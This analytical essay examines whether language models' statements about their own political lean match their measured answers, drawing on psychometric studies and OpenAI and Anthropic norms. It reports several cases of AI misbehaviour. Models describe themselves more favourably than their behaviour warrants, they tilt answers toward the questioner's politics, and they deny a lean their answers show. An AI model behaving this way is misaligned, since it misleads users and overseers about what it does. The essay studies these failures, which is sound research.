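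The right reliability to use depends on what counts as an error. When Sakhawat and colleagues repeated the Political Compass Test ten times per model, differences between models accounted for 90% of the variance in economic scores, which implies a reliability of about 0.9. But those scores correlated at only 0.55 with those from the SapplyValues questionnaire. If both questionnaires measure the same lean equally well, that correlation estimates the reliability of each. *Framing the Narrative* reports a similar correlation, 0.58, between multiple-choice and open-text scores, which fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. This comparison uses matched answers from seven models, so it is only a rough guide to differences between models.

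If the reliability of self-reports is still 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.2 rises after correction to 0.22 when the lean's reliability is 0.9 and to 0.28 when it is 0.55, so the relationship is weak in both cases.

The correction applies only to comparisons across models. If every model placed itself three points to the right of its measured lean, the correlation would be perfect and every self-report would be wrong. If every model claimed to be neutral, the correlation would be undefined because the self-reports wouldn't vary. The formula also assumes that the errors are random and independent. A model that has its self-report in context while it takes the test may adjust its answers to match, which would raise the observed correlation.

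### Errors in one direction

For a single model, the direction of the errors is more informative. Random instability should put the measured lean to the left of the self-report about as often as to the right. If a model repeatedly claims neutrality and repeatedly scores left of centre, its errors need an explanation other than random instability.

One can split the error into the two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

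GPT-3.5's economic scores under two wordings were −1.5 and −3.2. If the model claimed that its answers were neutral, meaning zero on the test, the claim would be off by an average of 2.35 points. The mean squared error would be 6.2, which is the square of that average (5.5) plus the variance of the scores (0.7). Movement between the wordings would therefore account for about 12% of the squared error, and the steady gap between the claim and the scores would account for the rest.

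The result is very different for GPT-5 if the settings include different questioners. If the default setting (−1.07) and the conservative questioner (+0.47) were equally common, its average score would be −0.30. A claim of neutrality would then be close to right on average but wrong in both settings, and movement between the two would account for 87% of its error.

Instability explains little of a false claim of neutrality if only the wording varies, but it can explain most of the claim if the questioner's politics vary too. In the second case, the model's answers shift in a predictable direction, and the model could mention that in its self-report.

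### Self-reports about conduct

Most of the 2026 studies that compare self-reports with behaviour concern personality and conduct, not politics. They show what kinds of mistakes models make when they describe themselves, but their numbers may not apply to political self-reports.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) comes closest to the worked example above. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers to the direct questions grouped into five traits, each with an internal reliability of at least 0.93. Human raters then scored samples of the models' writing for the same traits.

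The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so accurate self-reports could have reached correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78. Even after correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were between −0.18 and 0.26. Raters agreed most about how guarded the models were, but the uncorrected correlation for that trait was −0.14. The correlation for the fifth trait, verbosity, was 0.40 before correction and 0.71 after, but the uncertainty range included zero.

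A reliability of 0.93 may be too high. Contreras also asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four options, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions (an average correlation of −0.07). If answers to the scenarios also count as self-reports, then self-reports are unstable, and this could explain much more of the gap. But choosing an action in a scenario may be closer to behaviour than to self-description, in which case the result is another example of self-reports failing to match behaviour.

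Contreras's results also give reason for caution about political studies that use language models to label answers. Self-reports of responsiveness, which roughly means being a helpful, engaged assistant, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A political self-report could likewise appear accurate because the model giving it and the model judging its answers share assumptions.

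Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, models estimated how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback in various academic subjects. Across all nine, the predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the measured rates. Unreliable measurement can't explain this result, because Blandfort and Pawar excluded behaviour too noisy to predict and the models' predictions were consistent when repeated.

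Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models' self-reports mostly described AI assistants in general. They also erred in the models' favour, with rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those the models gave for a generic AI agent.

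A model that says "I have no political opinions" may be applying a general description of AI assistants to itself. Researchers could check by asking it about the political lean of AI assistants in general as well as its own. If it says that assistants tend to lean left but that it doesn't, it is making an exception for itself. If it calls all assistants neutral, it either has a mistaken theory about assistants or means something else by "neutral".

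*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' claims about their altruism with their choices, and it also found errors mostly in one direction. The models claimed 77.5% altruism on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. Eighteen overclaimed by more than five points, and only one underclaimed by that much. If the models were independent and errors in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Models trained in similar ways aren't independent, but random instability is still an implausible explanation.

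A difference in scales is more plausible, because a questionnaire score and a share of altruistic choices don't have the same units. The same problem affects one result in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models with realistic requests for advice. Every model rated itself below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, while most recommended the more impulsive action in over half of the scenarios. But a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive recommendations. The self-reports also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how ratings convert to percentages.

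Chance didn't cause that failure, because a model's repeated answers to the same request agreed more than 90% of the time on average. The models might still have given different advice if the researchers had reworded the requests.

### When the behaviour moves and the report doesn't

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, provide the clearest case of a moving target. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes on four specific tasks, then gave them the tasks, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. For each model they varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and a policy that the prompt described. They then checked whether the model's self-reports rose and fell with its behaviour:

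| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

On sycophancy, the self-reports were fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but moving the self-report out of the conversation changed how the model then behaved. The average correlation of −0.02 includes large reversals, such as −0.96 for one Qwen model. Random noise would give a correlation near zero, so these reversals were a systematic effect of the earlier text.

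Implicit bias, by contrast, was almost identical in the two set-ups, so instability can't explain why models' self-reports about it were wrong. A model's answers were more stereotyped under conditions where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

A political lean is probably partly stable and partly dependent on who is asking. Adjusting answers to suit the questioner resembles the sycophancy task, while a left lean that survives rewording is a more stable target for a self-report. If a researcher asks for a self-report and then gives a political test in the same conversation, the two may agree only because the model can see what it has just said. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between report and behaviour when these were measured in separate conversations, so a political study should also measure them separately.

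### ChatGPT's place on a European scale

At least one study has measured both a model's political self-report and its political lean. In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, Becchetti and Solferino (2025) asked ChatGPT 30 times to place itself on a left–right scale, which they recoded to run from 1 to 11 with the centre at 6. The average was 4.65, a little left of centre. They then asked it 16 questions from the European Social Survey and looked up where respondents who gave the same answers had placed themselves on the scale.

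Those people were on average 2.84 points further left than ChatGPT placed itself. ChatGPT therefore reported the direction of its lean correctly but understated its size. The reported confidence interval implies that its individual self-placements typically varied by about half a point, far too little to explain the gap. Its answers to the survey questions were also fairly stable, almost always staying within one step of their average.

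However, the method probably exaggerates the gap. Becchetti and Solferino matched ChatGPT's answer with the average answer of each left–right group, not with individuals' answers. For example, if 55% of centrists choose 1 ("agree strongly") on a five-point question and the other 45% average 2.7, the centrist average is about 1.8. The method would then match a ChatGPT answer of 1 with a group further left, even though most centrists gave the same answer. ChatGPT did answer 1 every time on both questions about gay rights.

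The gap also varied by topic, at 4.2 points on the environment, 3.9 on civil rights, 3.2 on inequality and 0.2 on the size of government, where it was not statistically significant. If ChatGPT just had a different idea of where the centre is, the gap should be about the same on every topic. Some of the variation may come from the matching method, which distorts the results most where ChatGPT's answers are most extreme. Any remaining variation suggests that a single self-placement can be about right on one issue and much too moderate on another.

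The study covers one unspecified version of ChatGPT, from early 2025 at the latest, which reported a lean, so it can't explain why an assistant would deny having one. It shows that a stable self-report can be wrong by a stable amount.

### Models told to answer as centrists

If models classify their default answers as centrist, they would naturally report being neutral. Debevc and colleagues infer something like this because models given a centrist persona scored close to their defaults. But those scores are close relative to the scores from other personas. The second-largest Gemma model's economic score moved from a default of −2.73 to +6.94 as a free-market libertarian and −7.42 as a Marxist, so a shift of a point or so looks small by comparison.

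The instruction made the largest Gemma model's answers much milder, on social statements (where "strongly" answers fell from 57% to 26%) as well as economic ones. This is further evidence against the inference, because the instruction should have changed nothing if the default were already what the models treat as centrist. The model evidently treats a centrist as someone with milder views than its default answers express.

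The side the answers took changed much less. The libertarian share of social answers went from 70% to 71%. We can compare the two effects on the economic axis by scoring strong answers as 2 and mild ones as 1, and assuming that strength doesn't depend on direction. By default, 71% of the answers lean left and 61% are strong, so the lean is (0.71 − 0.29) × 1.61 = 0.68 points to the left. With the centrist persona, 64% lean left and 21% are strong, so the lean is (0.64 − 0.36) × 1.21 = 0.34. The persona therefore halves the economic lean, and milder answers and changes of side each account for about half of the fall. The social lean falls only from 0.63 to 0.53, entirely because the answers are milder.

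Weak instruction-following can't be the reason in this model, because its economic answers were 84% left-leaning when it played a left-libertarian and 85% right-leaning when it played a right-libertarian. It is the likely reason in the smallest Gemma model, where the share of left-leaning answers stayed at 50% under every persona.

It remains unclear why a capable model playing a centrist still gives left-leaning answers to 64% of the economic statements. The model may have a distorted idea of centrists, or the test's centre may differ from where real centrists fall. Real centrists would also have to pick a side on every statement, and there's no reason to expect them to split evenly. If they gave left-leaning answers 64% of the time, the persona would be accurate and the model's default answers would be only slightly to the left of it.

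Playing a centrist is also a different task from describing oneself. A more direct test would show a model its own default answers, without saying whose they are, and ask it to place the respondent on a left–right scale. If the model placed the respondent in the centre, its idea of the centre would differ from the political test's. If it placed the respondent on the left but still called itself neutral, a different idea of the centre couldn't explain the mismatch.

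### Where the centre lies

Research on news articles gives some indication of where models put the centre, and it doesn't point one way. A model whose centre is too far left should see neutral articles as right-leaning. Sakhawat and colleagues found the opposite, with models often labelling neutral articles as left-leaning. On that evidence, the models' centre is to the right of the reference ratings, which would make left-leaning answers harder for them to mistake for neutral ones. (The models may also have a habit of answering "left" when unsure.)

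*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested models on 12,000 articles balanced across the three categories. Llama 3.1 rated articles as further right than their reference labels, as a model with a left-shifted centre would. The closed commercial models instead labelled too many articles "center", which suggests a wide centre more than a shifted one. A model that counts mild slants as central could call its own mild left lean neutral and be consistent with how it labels articles.

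Still, the left lean also appears when people judge models' responses, so it isn't just a product of where one questionnaire puts its zero. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) defines a neutral response as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. Using ratings from 7,434 participants, Stray found that default responses from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* also describes an earlier study in which users perceived a leftward slant in various models' answers when judging them in a US context.

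For models with a mild lean, though, whether "centrist" is true can depend on how the centre is defined. All 66 models that Barmettler tested were to the left of the average member of the Swiss lower house, by 3.6 times the standard deviation among the models, so a model that called itself centrist would be wrong if it meant close to the average member. But the parties nearest to the models' average position were the Green Liberals and the Centre party, so the label would be roughly right if it meant close to the parties in the middle.

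The measured error in a self-report also depends on the population used for comparison. In Becchetti and Solferino's data, ChatGPT's self-placement was off by 3.9 points against Czech respondents and by 0.6 against Croatian ones, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. On Aldahoul and colleagues' American scale, a model whose answers score 0.4 would be right of the median voter (about 0.3) but left of the midpoint between the two parties' strong supporters (0.5).

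## What a correct self-report would say

A model that knew its own answers perfectly could still mislead someone by saying "I am neutral", because people put the political centre in different places. It could instead say "I have no political views", "I lean left" or "it depends", or give a conditional report that names the setting, the usual direction of its answers, the main exceptions and the uncertainty.

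### What would make each report true

"I have no political views" can be read as a claim about a model's convictions or about its answers. Testing the answers can't refute the first claim. The second is true only if the model's answers don't depend on what the political statements mean. A model whose left-wing and right-wing positions average out to the middle still has views in this second sense.

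"I am neutral" can be true by one standard and false by another. A neutral model might match the average voter, sit halfway between two parties, help both sides equally well, or decline to take sides. Suppose a model's answers never take a position on whether abortion should be legal, but its persuasive essays are strong for one side and weak for the other. "I am neutral" would then be true of the positions it endorses but not of the help it gives. Readers need to know which standard the claim refers to before they can check it.

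"I lean left" is true if the model's answers tilt left in the settings the listener has in mind. Most assistants' answers do tilt left in the default setting. But the statement may mislead a listener into picturing a party activist, when the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested on real users' political questions mostly took no side. If the listener has mentioned being a conservative, the answers in that conversation may well tilt right.

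"It depends" is true of every model whose answers vary at all, and of most people too. Almost no evidence could disprove it, so the listener learns very little from it.

A conditional report can be wrong in many ways, such as getting the direction wrong, leaving out an important exception or being too confident. That is a point in its favour, because a listener can learn something from a claim that could have been wrong. In effect, the report is a set of the local claims that Röttger and colleagues recommend, made by the model about itself.

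### What each view would accept

On the measurement-error view, a correct report gives one position and a margin of error, such as "about three points left of centre, give or take one". On the artefact view, the model can only describe past results, such as that it picked mostly left-wing options on a certain questionnaire with a certain wording. On the dispositional view, the model should describe the pattern in its answers, which is close to what Törnberg and Schimmel mean when they call political bias a "response profile".

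| Self-report | Measurement-error view | Artefact view | Dispositional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no political views" | False if it denies a tilt | Correct if it means no general lean | False if it denies a pattern |
| "I am neutral" | True if the lean is near a stated centre | Unsupported | True if the answers stay near a stated centre in the settings that matter |
| "I lean left" | Correct for most assistants | True only of a named test | True of the default setting, but incomplete |
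| "It depends" | Mistakes noise for substance | True | True, but says too little |
| Conditional report | Correct, with more detail than necessary | Correct only about past tests | Correct |

If the artefact view is correct, a model would be right to deny having a general lean but wrong to call itself neutral, because neutrality is also a general position.

Researchers could also use a conditional report to test the views. They could write one from a model's answers in half of the settings and check it against the answers in the other half. If the report predicted those answers no better than guessing, the artefact view would be right that the model had no general pattern to report.

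### Scoring a report as a prediction

We can compare self-reports by turning each into a prediction. For example, a model might give the left-coded answer (the one more typical of people on the left) to 75% of questions by default, 30% when the questioner is conservative and 88% when progressive. These figures are illustrative but close to the middle of the ranges that Törnberg and Schimmel found.

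"No lean" can be read as a prediction of 50% in every setting. It misses by 25 percentage points in the default setting, 20 for the conservative and 38 for the progressive, so its squared errors are 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.1444, with a mean of 0.082. "I lean left", read as a prediction of 75% in every setting, is right in the default setting but misses by 45 points for the conservative and 13 for the progressive, for a mean squared error of 0.073. The table also shows the errors if 80% of conversations are in the default setting and 10% are with each kind of partisan.

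| Report, read as a prediction | Equal weights | Weights of 80%, 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No lean: 50% everywhere | 0.082 | 0.068 |
| Leans left: 75% everywhere | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| Best possible single figure | 0.062 (at 64%) | 0.021 (at 72%) |
| Conditional: 75%, 35% and 85% | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

With equal weights, "I lean left" is barely better than "no lean". When most people don't reveal their politics, its error is less than a third as large. So the value of a one-line report depends on which settings people use. If conservatives were the only users who revealed their politics, "I lean left" would be worse than "no lean" if they made up more than about 28% of conversations. The conditional report does well under either set of weights, even though two of its three figures are off by five and three points.

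A model can't improve its expected score by shading its report towards neutrality. Let Y be 1 when an answer is left-coded and 0 when it isn't, let q be the true share of left-coded answers in a setting, and let p be the prediction. Then

E[(p − Y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is smallest when p = q. The second term doesn't depend on the report and averages 0.168 across the three settings, so even a perfect report leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single answer. For comparison, a prediction of 50% always scores 0.25.

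However, a neutral model would not necessarily give the left-coded answer 50% of the time. If voters in the political middle would give it on 60% of these questions, then "I am neutral" predicts 60%. The mean squared error of that prediction is 0.064 with equal weights, which is lower than the error for "I lean left", and 0.035 when the default setting dominates, which is not lower. The score for claiming neutrality therefore depends on where the scorer puts the centre, even when the model's answers stay the same.

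A scorer also has to choose a percentage to represent "I lean left", and choosing 60% instead of 75% would give a different result. It would be fairer to ask the model for its own percentages.

### Two model answers

An ordinary user doesn't need percentages. If someone asked the imaginary model whether it was politically biased, a good short answer would be:

> I try not to take sides on contested political questions, but in tests that make me choose, I pick the left-leaning option more often than the right-leaning one. My answers can also shift towards the views of the person I'm talking to. If that matters for your question, you can ask me for the strongest case on each side and compare them.

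This self-report takes no position on any issue. It includes "in tests that make me choose" because the user might otherwise assume that every reply is slanted. The last sentence gives the user a way to check, although the essays a model writes for each side could be unequal too.

An auditor needs enough detail to try to prove the model wrong:

> This report covers one version of me, in English, with no system prompt. On 500 multiple-choice policy questions, I gave the left-coded answer 75% of the time. The figure was 30% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative and 88% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive. Ten rewordings of the instruction changed the 75% figure by up to four points. I leaned left most strongly on climate and welfare, but gave the right-coded answer more often on policing. Voters in the political middle gave the left-coded answer to about 60% of the same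 questions, so 50% isn't a neutral score. In free text, I took no side in about 70% of replies. I know these figures because my developer gave me the test results. I have no results for other languages or long conversations, and a system prompt with political instructions could change all of these figures. For a new set of similar questions, with no sign of the user's politics, I expect between 65% and 85% left-coded answers.

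All of these numbers are invented. The last sentence is the most useful for an audit because it predicts a result the auditor doesn't have yet.

### Evasive, borrowed and shifting reports

A model could avoid ever being shown wrong by answering "it depends", or by giving a range so wide that it always contains the truth. Forecasters penalise overly wide ranges with a standard measure called the interval score, where lower is better. For a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it.

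For the imaginary model, the report "between 30% and 88%" scores 0.58 in every setting. "Between 70% and 80%" scores 0.10 by default but 8.1 for the conservative questioner and 1.7 for the progressive one, an average of 3.3. A conditional report that gave a correct ten-point range for each setting would score 0.10. A vague report therefore does better than a falsely confident one, as it should, but worse than a specific report that is right. "It depends" with no range is equivalent to "between 0% and 100%" and scores 1.

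A second objection is that a model may know its lean only from published tests of earlier models. This is quite likely, given the evidence that models' self-reports often describe AI assistants in general. A report based on those tests can still be accurate, because most assistants lean left. But it will be wrong when a model's lean differs from that of earlier models, as Grok's did after xAI moved its answers to the right, and users most need a correct report in those cases.

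Weeber and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of the same model. Researchers could ask each version to describe its own politics. If both gave the same description, they would be repeating what they had read rather than reporting their own leanings.

A self-report can be accurate without introspection. A person can learn about a habit from a friend, and a developer can test a finished model and put the results in its system prompt. Putting them in the weights would take further training, which could change the lean. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its guidelines for models in August 2026. A known political lean is arguably such a limit.

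The report itself may also change with the wording of the question and who asks it. Suppose the imaginary model reports a right lean to conservatives and a left lean to everyone else. Each report correctly describes the answers its listener will get, but a conservative would come away with a false idea of how the model answers other people. A conditional report avoids this because it covers all the settings, so it need not change with the listener. An auditor should therefore ask for it several times, in separate conversations and with different apparent questioners, and count disagreement between the versions as error.

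### Declining to share a view and denying a tendency

A model can decline to share its political views without denying that it has a political tendency. This answers the remaining objection, which is that developers don't want their models to volunteer political opinions, and a model that admits to leaning left may seem to be doing that. A judge can likewise refuse to discuss her politics without making any claim about them, but if she says that her rulings show no political pattern, anyone can check that claim against the rulings.

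OpenAI's published examples mix reticence with denial. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to present context on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to clearly condemn slavery and genocide. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one approved reply begins "I don't have any opinions on that". When a user asks which of two presidents it prefers, the approved reply is that it doesn't have "personal political beliefs", which is a denial, and that it tries not to pick sides, which is reticence. The denial may be true of the model's convictions, but many users will hear it as a claim that the answers have no tilt.

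In a third example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes". The reply is a joke, but it describes the choice as random. When researchers force models to choose, the choices mostly aren't random, and a coin flip is a poor description of a model that picks the left-coded answer 75% of the time.

The same document has the rule that would fix this. By default, OpenAI forbids models to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and asks them to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising. A known tilt is surely such information when a user asks whether the model is biased. A model can say "My answers tend to come out left of centre" without giving an opinion on affirmative action or anything else, because that is a factual claim about its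 outputs. The document's rule against sycophancy also applies, since it requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question.

Anthropic's wording is closer to plain reticence. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, and lists some of the character traits Anthropic has trained models on since early 2024. One trait has the model say of abortion, gun control and similar topics that "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion", which leaves open whether the model has a lean.

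A more troublesome trait has the model try to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The model could learn to give balanced answers, which would make "I am neutral" closer to true. It could also learn not to mention a tilt that its answers still have. An honest report of a left lean would go against the letter of this trait, so training on the trait could make the self-report less accurate if the lean remained.

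Both companies' norms are also defaults that operators can change. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI counts the reply "I don't have any opinions on that" as a violation in that case, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic lets API customers configure Claude to reflect their own values. An accurate general report therefore has to allow for instructions that the user can't see.

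OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025, August 2026 and on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October version as organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A tilt in a model's answers is part of what it does, so this value is a reason to give the conditional report. The October update changed some defaults, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's notes on the December and August updates mention no change to the guidance on political opinions. The 2025 examples are therefore a reasonable, though not certain, guide to OpenAI's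 current approach.

The new version adds an explanation of how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's preferences, which could make a correct self-report harder to give. If an assistant remembers a user's politics from months ago, the conversation may fall under the "conservative questioner" setting even though the user hasn't mentioned politics in it.

Published norms also describe what a company wants, and models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, all now old, against their developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test suite for how well models follow the Model Spec, described in *Introducing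 Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

Neither company's published bias test is a political questionnaire. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage without a good reason.

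The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. When bias appeared, one of the three most common forms was the model presenting opinions as its own.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly 10% of the political ones could be biased without contradicting the estimate. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

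OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative questioner moved the models they tested further than a progressive one. The results are compatible because OpenAI measured bias in free-text replies, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a forced choice moved from its default. But a model that reported "I adapt more to conservatives" would be right about Törnberg and Schimmel's test and possibly wrong about OpenAI's, so a conditional report has to specify the answer format as well as the questioner.

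Anthropic's test compares a model's replies to pairs of matching requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The researchers used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A model scores well on even-handedness if its two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The grader separately recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

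| Model | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the results aren't fully comparable. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably affect them. The test also focused on US politics and single replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, which could have biased the results in Claude's favor. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But the two models may share a lean, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

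Even-handedness and political lean are different things. Törnberg and Schimmel tested three of the models from Anthropic's even-handedness test, without system prompts. On the Political Compass Test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 to +2, while Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42. Llama treated the two sides least equally in Anthropic's test but was closest to the centre on the questionnaire. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Llama's even-handedness score is the least certain. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the Claude and GPT-5 graders disagreed most about Llama, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that sounded helpful but didn't follow the prompt.

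Claude Sonnet 4.5 could accurately say "I help both sides about equally well, but if you make me choose, I tend to pick left-leaning answers". "I am neutral" would accurately describe its help but not its forced choices. Even-handedness scores don't show which way a model leans, since a model that wrote better essays for conservatives would lose as many points as one that wrote better essays for liberals.

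None of OpenAI's five faults or Anthropic's three criteria covers whether a model describes its own lean accurately. OpenAI's grader might penalise an accurate answer such as "my answers tend to lean left" by classing it as a political opinion. Since OpenAI built the evaluation partly to train its models, that error would teach them to deny their lean. The companies could check for this by including accurate descriptions of a measured lean among the replies they grade. They could also ask each model to predict its results before the test, and publish the predictions next to the scores.
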